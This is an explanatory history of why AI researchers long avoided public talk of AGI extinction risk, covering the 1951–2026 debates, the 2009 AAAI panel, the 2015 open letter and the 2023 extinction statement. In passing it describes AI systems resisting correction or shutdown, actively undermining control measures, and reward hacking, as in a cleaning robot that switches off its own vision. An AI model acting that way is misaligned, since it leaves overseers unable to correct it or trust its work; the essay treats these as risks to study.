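# The stigma on talking about AGI risk and how it broke down in 2023

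## What does it mean to say that talk of AGI risk carried a stigma?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble, the group wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It hoped to make this easier by creating common knowledge of these concerns, so that each expert would know how many others shared them and that the others knew this too.

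The remark is a little odd because the prominent people who signed the sentence already had a platform. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The preamble does not specify what the difficulty was, and the group's website still carried the same wording in November 2026.

Stigma is the usual explanation for why machine learning researchers kept quiet about AGI risk for years. A researcher who talked in public about AI destroying humanity risked sounding like a fan of science fiction. This explanation is partly right, but it fits only researchers who already believed in the risk. Those who did not believe in it had no concern to hide, even if they came to believe in it in 2023.

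### The risk in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary widely. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, complained that the term had become a moving goalpost and proposed defining it as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, scored across ten equally weighted abilities. On their scale GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, reached 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, reached 57%. The best-known surveys of AI researchers use a more demanding concept, "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A researcher could consistently think that AGI is close and high-level machine intelligence is far away. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations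 for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued that an AI system might cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level or fully general intelligence.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management (2026)* gives a range of futures that would count, from dystopias to the "complete marginalization of humanity", in which people survive but cannot regain control. Critch and Krueger wrote about extinction in particular because it is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. But extinction is also the outcome that sounds most like a film plot.

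Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by a group of more than 100 experts chaired by Bengio, concentrates on severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include an active form, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to control them, and a passive form, in which people give up control themselves.

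The argument for worry begins with the possibility that researchers may build machines that outperform people at most things, perhaps within years and perhaps not for decades. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second, according to Bengio in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, while computers can pass on what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a machine will pursue what its makers intended. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but the same kind of error could lead a system that plans well to resist correction, because it would fail at its goal if somebody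 switched it off. Bengio (2023) argued in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that even a small probability of this deserves attention because the loss could be so large. One can dispute every step of the argument. Active loss of control requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity, and a reasonable person can doubt that all three will occur together.

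### Four reasons for saying nothing

Stigma, as the word is used here, is a cost in reputation, funding or career that falls on a person for raising a subject, whatever the quality of the argument. The last clause matters most. A referee who rejects a paper on AI catastrophe because its reasoning fails imposes no stigma; a referee who rejects it on reading the title does. Laughter is the plainest case, since nobody has to find a flaw in order to laugh. Krueger (2023), in *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, began with a White House press conference at which the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter at a question about whether it was "crazy" to fear that AI would kill everyone on Earth. (None of this bears on whether the fear is correct. People can treat a false idea unfairly too.)

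Silence alone is poor evidence of stigma. A researcher who never mentioned extinction may not have believed in the risk, may not have been interested in it, may have kept quiet for tactical reasons, or may have feared ridicule and career damage.

Researchers who said nothing about extinction because they doubted the risk were being candid. Bengio recalled that before 2023, human-level AI seemed to him decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that he found it hard to feel threatened. He expected society to benefit greatly long before any danger arrived. The events of 2023 did not convince everyone, either. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam described a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". That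 result could mean that the researchers did not believe in the threat, or only that they ranked other problems higher.

Lack of interest is different again, because the researcher has no settled view to express. Critch and Krueger listed several historical reasons why so little technical writing on the subject existed in 2020, and two of them fit here. Computer scientists had no custom of discussing the possible harms of their own work in print, and human survival is an awkward objective for any single researcher to take on. Some people had also considered the topic and decided that it distracted from nearer problems. An essay in Noema made this case against the extinction statement, naming mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse as more pressing. A researcher who agrees with that essay may say nothing about extinction but speak openly about other problems.

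Tactical caution describes someone who takes the risk at least half seriously but thinks that talking about it will do harm. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects the arguments that talk of superintelligence spreads fear, slows the adoption of useful systems, and feeds the cycle of hype and disappointment that has previously ended in an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up. One writer in that survey even suggested encouraging experts to play down AGI to calm the public. These are harms to the field or to society, not necessarily to the speaker. Many of the people who gave this advice were sceptics about the risk, so their writings show that the argument for keeping quiet was available but are weak evidence of how many worried researchers followed it.

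The word "stigma" properly applies when people avoided talking about AGI risk because they feared ridicule or damage to their careers. Critch and Krueger pointed out that AI as an existential risk first became popular as a science-fiction trope, and that press reports had relied on the fictional version, which they called "a deterrent for some academics". They did not estimate how many academics were deterred.

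One person can have several of these reasons at once, and stigma can strengthen the others. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), the print version of his magazine article, Krueger wrote that he had known the arguments about AI systems seeking power and resisting shutdown, but had assumed that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying. Ten years in the field persuaded him that the main reasons were cultural and historical. If he is right, stigma kept people who believed in the risk quiet, and also gave others an excuse not to read the arguments, so some of them never came to believe in it.

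Self-silencing means holding back a view because of how one expects listeners to respond. Kristie Dotson, in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), introduced the term "testimonial smothering" for one form of it, in which a speaker cuts her testimony down to what her audience seems able and willing to take in. Dotson was writing about members of oppressed groups. She argued that smothering typically occurs when listeners could easily misunderstand the testimony and harm could follow if they did, when they have shown the speaker that they are not competent to receive it, and when their incompetence stems, or appears to stem, from a harmful kind of ignorance. One of her examples, which Mohamed (2022) retells in *A Taxonomy of Testimonial Smothering*, is the writer Cassandra Byers Harvin, who told a white woman in a public library that she was researching how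 to raise black sons. When the woman asked how that was any different from raising white sons, Harvin kept her answer to herself and politely pretended to be running out of time. The corresponding case in machine learning is a researcher who believes that AI could end in catastrophe but, in front of colleagues who have already scoffed at the idea, talks only about the parts of the work that they will accept.

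### Telling the reasons apart

All four kinds of silence look the same from outside. They differ in what the researcher would say where speaking carries no penalty, and in what happens when the penalty for speaking in public falls.

| Reason for silence | What the person says in private or in an anonymous survey | What happens when speaking becomes cheap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disbelief | The risk is negligible or very remote | Nothing, unless new evidence changes the belief |
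| Lack of interest | No settled view | Little, until events force the subject on them |
| Tactical caution | The risk is real, but public talk would backfire | The person speaks only if talk now looks useful |
| Fear of ridicule or career cost | The risk is real, and colleagues would react badly | The person speaks, with the same beliefs as before |

Private statements are the most direct evidence of stigma, but they are usually the hardest to check. Interviews help. *Risks from advanced AI June 2022* (2022), a talk, describes interviews with AI researchers about advanced AI and its risks, conducted before the subject became respectable. Other private statements reach the public secondhand. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced a post that the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said that many executives and senior researchers "couch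 their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If accurate, this is self-silencing by people near the top of the industry, but it is one departing employee's report of what others said, and it does not show whether they were protecting themselves or their companies.

Researchers take little risk by giving an unpopular answer in an anonymous survey. In a 2016 survey that Critch and Krueger quote, the median researcher gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, reported the same 5% median from a survey in 2022. So there was a fair amount of concern before anyone organised a public statement. But surveys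 of this kind measure belief, not the reasons for silence, and a researcher could answer 5% without feeling silenced. They also cannot show whether there was pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group share a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do.

Later testimony depends on memory, which can be unreliable. By the second half of 2023 worry about AI had gained some prestige, and a person might have liked to claim they had worried early. Bengio instead admitted that he had read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and understood its argument intellectually, yet went on feeling good about his own research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. His account is easier to believe because it is unflattering. It places him somewhere between disbelief and lack of interest, far from someone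 who was worried and hid it.

The best sign of stigma would be a researcher who held the same estimate of the risk in 2021 and 2023 but stated it publicly only in 2023. Bengio does not fit this pattern, because his beliefs changed along with his public statements. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, he shortened his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. For most of the people who signed the extinction statement, nobody has a dated record of their beliefs to compare with the signature.

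### Timeline

- February 2009: A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened by its president, Eric Horvitz, meets at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of AI. Its members are largely sceptical of an "intelligence explosion". Horvitz signs the extinction statement 14 years later.
- May 2015: With the press fixed on the fears of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, Krakovna (2015), in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, points readers to a list of what prominent AI researchers themselves think.
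- 2016: The first of the large surveys finds a median probability of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome.
- June 2020: Critch and Krueger write that they know of no technical research agenda that explicitly discusses existential risk from AI at length.
- 2022: In a survey of 327 members of the language-processing community, 36% call a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war plausible, a figure cited in *Measuring the Machine* (2026).
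- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter, which asks for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio signs.
- 1 May 2023: News breaks that Hinton has left Google, in order to speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- 3 February 2026: Bengio and his co-authors release the second *International AI Safety Report*, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).
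- September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns of extinction. Other AI researchers back the warning and the Pentagon rejects it, as Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports.
- November 2026: More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

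## How did AI researchers treat talk of AGI risk before 2023?

In 1951 Alan Turing, who had worked out the mathematical theory of the computer in the 1930s, said on the BBC radio programme The '51 Society that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The heresy in the title of his talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), was the claim that machines could think at all.

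In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture at IBM, the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that once a machine is good enough to design a better machine, an "explosion" will follow, which could end in a Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". In 1965 he called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, later quoted that passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

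Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made a fuller argument, based on machines that already existed. Checkers programs that learned from past games could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. They also worked much faster than people. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that it might therefore be too late to switch such a machine off by the time anyone understood what it was doing. People had to be sure in advance that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of Wiener's examples was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed. This is recognisably the modern argument about misspecified goals, and it appeared in *Science*, one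 of the most prestigious journals.

Wiener met resistance, and wrote that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they assumed a machine can produce only what someone put into it. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the checkers program, defended that assumption in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine's apparent intentions were the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them. The idea of subsidiary intentions leaves room for Wiener's worry, since the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", one of his illustrations, was also following orders. But Samuel responded with an argument, and Wiener's standing did not suffer. U.S. News & World Report introduced him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* as one of the world's foremost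 computer experts and asked whether machines might get the upper hand. "There is, definitely, that danger," he replied, if people failed to take a realistic attitude.

### When did the subject become disreputable?

The stigma has no clear starting date. Fear of machines was already associated with science fiction by 1964, when Burck's Fortune feature *Will the computer outwit man?* linked it to Frankenstein's monster and the androids in "the bombastic pages of today's science-fiction magazines". But Wiener and Good could still raise the danger as serious scientists in those years, so the association with fiction cannot have created the stigma on its own.

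Samuel's tone, at least, had changed by the early 1980s. In 1960 he had said that Wiener was wrong about machines, but by 1981 he was also criticizing Wiener himself. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers saved in a computer file dated March 1981, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified. These are one man's notes, though, and he had disagreed with Wiener's view for two decades.

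The subject more likely lost respectability because different people had taken it up. Turing, Wiener and Good were eminent scientists writing about machines they knew. By the 2000s the best-known voices were Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Vinge had popularised the "Singularity", a moment when smarter-than-human machines end the human era, and Kurzweil looked forward to it. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel the idea's impact. When the leaders of AI research officially examined the subject in 2008, they treated it as an idea from outside their field.

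### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the field's main learned society. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI still lists the panel's 25 members, including the chairs. They included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the future AAAI president Thomas Dietterich, and Andrew Ng, who became one of the best-known sceptics about AGI risk. The panel did not include Vinge, Kurzweil or Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who was already writing about superintelligence.

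Horvitz's terms of reference for the panel included the possible "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", and he asked the members to separate myths from real possibilities in the public's fears. The panel split into three groups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on pace, concerns and control, and the other two covered nearer-term disruption and ethical and legal questions. After several months of email and telephone calls, 19 members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. Horvitz and Selman chose the place partly for its symbolism, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA research.

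Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, did not want to press the parallel with the biologists very far. The biologists had faced an urgent problem in the middle of a moratorium, whereas AI, they wrote, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its own practitioners found somewhat disappointing. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion (the process Good had described), a coming singularity, and large-scale loss of control. In their account, the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on such outcomes and overlooked the more ordinary problems of putting AI to use.

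McAllester's group proposed telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Researchers would explain the reasons for "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm" and turn attention back to shorter-term challenges that people could act on. The panel's members still agreed that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

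Horvitz and Selman gave only one reason for the comfort, the slow pace of progress, perhaps because their report was an interim one. AAAI's page on the study links only to that report and to slides from a briefing, not to a final version.

The summary also did not reflect at least one large disagreement. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, talked to McAllester that summer and recounted the conversation in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester thought that computers would definitely out-think people eventually, and that it could happen within a couple of decades. He expected two milestones, first computers that people can easily converse with, and then a chain reaction in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. So the chair of the group that reported on an intelligence explosion thought that something like one was certain to come. He did not address whether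 it would be dangerous. Fortnow disagreed with him completely, but reported the view without any sign of scandal. McAllester's *AI Safety* (2024) slides for his deep learning course begin with the extinction statement.

The press portrayed the study differently than its chairs did. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) opened with scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, though the reporter later explained that they generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence. Fortnow thought the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". Horvitz told the newspaper that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that in some ways resembled the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven at the end of time. Mitchell, who had gone to Asilomar thinking the best-known prophets of the Singularity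 were badly wrong, came away wanting to be more outspoken, mainly about the collection of personal data.

This was not clearly stigma. The president of a learned society does not usually set up an official inquiry into a taboo subject, and most of the panel's members seem simply to have disbelieved in the danger and said so. But whether or not the panel intended it, a younger researcher who took loss of control seriously now knew that the field's leaders considered this a preoccupation of novelists and futurists, and proposed to tell the public so.

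### How one of the chairs remembered it

Selman looked back on the panel in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. He recalled a general feeling in 2009 that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. He added in brackets that the warnings "came from outside AI, and were felt to be too alarmist", a reason missing from the interim report. This reason concerns the source and tone of the warnings rather than any flaw in the argument, and it is about as close as the documents come to a panel member describing stigma.

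According to Selman's slides, sentiment had changed five years later among "a good fraction of AI researchers". His main explanation was technical. After more than fifty years, machine perception was starting to work. Researchers had built planning and reasoning methods that assumed perceptual inputs would eventually be available, and even Stanley, the robot car that Thrun's team built in 2005, had driven more or less "blind". Now neural networks could supply those inputs. Most of the field had abandoned neural networks and had not predicted their return. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were also spending on a scale unprecedented in AI.

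On this account, many researchers had been sincerely calm about the risk and changed their minds because the evidence changed. Selman did not say how he measured the shift, and he was addressing people who had travelled to Puerto Rico to discuss the risk. He also saw no consensus on what to do. He thought a ban on autonomous lethal drones looked achievable but restricting the underlying techniques, such as face recognition, would be much harder, and he preferred to build safeguards into the systems themselves.

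### Superintelligence and the open letter

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. He argued that a machine far more capable than people would have reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown, whatever its final goal. The book reached a wide public, and famous people outside AI research, including Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, voiced alarm. Markoff (2015), in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, contrasted their fears with what robots could actually do at the time. The publicity made the subject impossible for machine learning researchers to ignore, but it also strengthened the association with *The Terminator*, a film about killer robots.

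The Puerto Rico conference, held from 2 to 5 January 2015, was an attempt to bring the discussion to people who built AI. The organising committee included Horvitz, Selman, the three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Norvig. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), one three-hour session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Bostrom, Selman, Musk and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn as speakers. Mitchell, Dietterich and Boden came from the AAAI panel, which had discussed the futurists in their absence in 2009, and now shared a programme with Vinge, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of work on AI risk.

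The Future of AI meeting was held in private. The organisers admitted no media and forbade anyone to share another person's statements without permission, in order "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions". *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted at the time that they did not announce the meeting until it was over. Companies often want such rules for commercial reasons, but the organisers evidently expected people to talk more frankly about human-level AI without reporters present.

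The public result, six years after the AAAI panel, was an open letter calling for research on AI safety. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, including Russell, Horvitz, Norvig, all three DeepMind founders and Dietterich, by then AAAI's president. AAAI's own *AI Magazine* (2015) reprinted the letter with an editor's note that put the number of signatures at nearly 7,000, "including many AAAI Fellows".

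But the letter's wording made it easy to sign. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), opens with a call for research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) opened the companion paper on research priorities with almost the same phrase. A signer could take "pitfalls" to mean unemployment, faulty software or the end of humanity. The signatures therefore show that safety research had become respectable, but they are weak evidence of how many signers feared extinction.

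Many journalists took it as a warning about killer robots anyway. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, a Popular Science writer who posted on Slashdot as malachiorion (2015) accused them of deliberately misreading it. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for a research programme. Researchers could now get funding to work on the subject, though they could not be sure how newspapers would describe them.

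### Overpopulation on Mars

The most quoted reply came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He told the news site Fusion that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might live on Mars one day, perhaps hundreds of years from now, and suffer from its pollution, he said, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now" (interview reposted by Robohub, 27 February 2015; available from Splinter as *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*).

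People usually quote a shorter version. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported it from a conference the following March: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." A year later Ng repeated the comparison at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), and added that hype about evil AI was whitewashing a more serious problem, the loss of jobs. The change of wording matters somewhat, because Ng was originally explaining his own choice of research topic, while the short version applies to anyone who worries at all and makes them sound a little ridiculous.

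Ng told Fusion that human learning must work very differently from machine learning. Translation systems had read far more parallel English and Chinese text than any human could in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need new ideas that nobody yet had, so he did not know how anyone could work productively on the danger. His disbelief in a near-term risk was sincere and openly stated. The weak point in his argument was the word "evil". He saw no path from existing software to sentience or malice, but Wiener's war machine would be dangerous without either if it had a badly chosen goal and enough ability to pursue it.

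Russell answered the analogy in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He pointed out that nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas the world was pouring money and talent into ever more capable AI. He said a closer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe or drink there. He also argued that a distant danger can justify early work if the remedy takes a long time, as it might with an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years.

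Russell took on other dismissals in the same book. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that a machine could exceed people on every dimension that matters. He added that it wouldn't even need to, since people count as smarter than chimpanzees even though chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory. The Slate Star Codex reviewer enjoyed the rebuttals but remarked that Russell was not "exactly oozing respect" for the people he was rebutting. Both sides showed some scorn, but in 2015 most of the profession sided with the researchers who laughed at the risk.

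### "Accidents" instead of extinction

Ng had said that he did not know how to work productively on the problem. A year later Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, with colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published a list of things to work on. In place of a superintelligence they used an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which it could go wrong:

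- It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a negative side effect).
- It switches off its own vision, so that it no longer finds any mess (reward hacking).
- It can rarely ask people whether they have lost anything, so it must learn from few answers what to throw away (the problem of scalable oversight).
- It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
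- It carries habits that worked in one building into another where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

In the side-effect and reward-hacking examples, the machine's purpose is not quite the one its designers wanted, which is the problem Wiener described in 1960. Amodei and colleagues called all five problems "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design.

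"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) deliberately framed AI safety as a problem of accidents. Much public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent agents with misspecified goals, but the paper argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Its survey of related work put Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, under the heading "Futurist Community". It credited MIRI with studying several of the same problems, "albeit at a more philosophical level".

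"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a poor example of testimonial smothering, in which speakers cut down a message to suit their audience. Two of its co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico, so they had certainly heard the larger argument, and the paper did not conceal it. It cited the literature on superintelligence, called the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge", and sought an approach that would stay relevant as systems became more powerful. The co-authors may simply have thought that experiments on small failures were the best way to learn about large ones. Their stated reason was precision, which is a good scientific reason whether or not they also had a social one.

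Whatever the motive, researchers adopted the vocabulary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the list "a commonly cited taxonomy for AI safety" and applies three of its problems to real cases. A graduate student could now work on reward hacking and explain it to a supervisor without mentioning human extinction. The drawback was that someone could read a fair amount of safety research and never learn that some of the people who wrote it were worried about human survival.

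In June 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote in the preface to ARCHES that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They had reviewed five earlier agendas, including *Concrete Problems*, the priorities that accompanied the 2015 letter, and a 2014 agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that had "superintelligence" in its title. Researchers had written technical papers about very powerful machines, and Critch and Krueger acknowledged a large volume of thinking about existential risk, much of it informal or non-technical. They thought technical agendas lacked such discussion partly because existential risk overlaps with smaller-scale problems, and authors tend to explain their work through the more concrete case.

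| Document | Word for the harm | How the authors treated the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | "Radical outcomes" | Unlikely, and the public should hear so |
| Open letter, 2015 | "Potential pitfalls" | Left to the reader |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | "Accidents" | Not needed for a productive discussion |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | "Human extinction" | The stated subject |

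Even Critch and Krueger worded their argument carefully. They said that their main goal was not to argue that an AI catastrophe was likely, and that the AI systems of 2020 posed no existential risk. They examined 29 research directions for their relevance to human survival, and people would pursue many of them anyway for unrelated reasons. They also listed impaired discussion of existential safety among the social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely.

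### The people who spoke anyway

Some of the most successful people in AI had talked about the danger in public for years, which makes it hard to claim that the field was generally silent. Hassabis made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google, which the Fusion journalist contrasted with Ng's remarks. Legg appeared on the panel about an intelligence explosion in Puerto Rico. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Late that year he founded OpenAI with a group that included Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who had both been in Puerto Rico. None of them seems to have had trouble raising money or hiring researchers afterwards.

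These founders ran their own companies, so they did not answer to referees or hiring committees, and a reputation for thinking about superintelligence may even have helped them recruit people who wanted to build it. The academics who spoke most freely were also protected by their standing. Russell had written the textbook from which much of the profession learned AI, and Horvitz and Dietterich had both led AAAI. The documents from these years contain much less about doctoral students and junior faculty, who had the most to lose, and no record of anyone losing a post or a grant for raising AGI risk.

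AI leaders also differed in how openly they discussed the risk. Altman wrote about the survival of humanity in 2015, but Hassabis, explaining the ethics board to the journalist Steven Levy, said only that AI could be used for good or bad and that "we have to make sure that it's used responsibly". Both men signed the extinction statement in 2023, which repeated what Altman had already published but was much blunter than what Hassabis had told Levy.

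## Why did researchers avoid the subject?

Unlike Altman and Hassabis, most researchers had to think about referees, funders and employers. Several people have tried to explain why these researchers said so little, but most of those commentators were alarmed about AGI themselves, so they had some motive to look for bad reasons.

Two of these accounts are also not independent, because David Krueger co-wrote ARCHES in 2020 and then wrote the 2023 New Scientist article on why his colleagues dismissed the risk. Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, reports Krueger's belief that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. The longest list of reasons for playing down the risk is by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, called the more extreme doubters "deniers"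 and compared them to people who deny climate change. A longer survey with the same main title, by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the objections are wrong.

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers directly. Gates released 11 anonymised conversations in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) and announced a formal study of another 86. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates paid people to take part. The invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors who received it replied, which tilted the sample towards friendly people with time to talk. Most of those interviewed had not thought much about the world 50 or more years ahead, and had not heard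 of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Most of them, then, were not leaving the subject out of their papers to hide a worry about it.

Critch and Krueger treated poor discussion as a danger in its own right. Too many false alarms could make any talk of existential risk seem inflammatory. The subject could become attached to a political party, as climate change has. Researchers could decide that some findings were too dangerous to share and stop working together on safety. People could also dismiss the subject because it reminded them of an exciting film. Critch and Krueger presented nearly all of these as possibilities, not as a description of how researchers felt in 2020. But they recommended finding out whether AI researchers "feel comfortable honestly expressing" their views to each other and to the public. They proposed no technical research for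 this and thought social scientists might help.

### Science fiction and the press

A researcher who mentioned dangerous AI could expect listeners to picture the Terminator. Critch and Krueger wrote that this deterred some academics, and quoted the astronomer Martin Rees on how hard it is to persuade the public of real catastrophes amid "'end of the world' Hollywood productions". Someone who expects that reaction may avoid the subject, or discuss only the parts that don't bring a film to mind.

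A White House briefing on 30 March 2023, the day after the Future of Life Institute released the pause letter, shows the kind of reaction researchers could expect. According to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Peter Doocy of Fox News said that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw "profound risks to society and humanity" in AI, and asked whether the administration would regulate it. Jean-Pierre gave an ordinary policy answer about the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written in Time that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?"

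The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She repeated that there was a comprehensive process in place and said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, but she ended the exchange by thanking him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", the detention of the journalist Evan Gershkovich in Russia.

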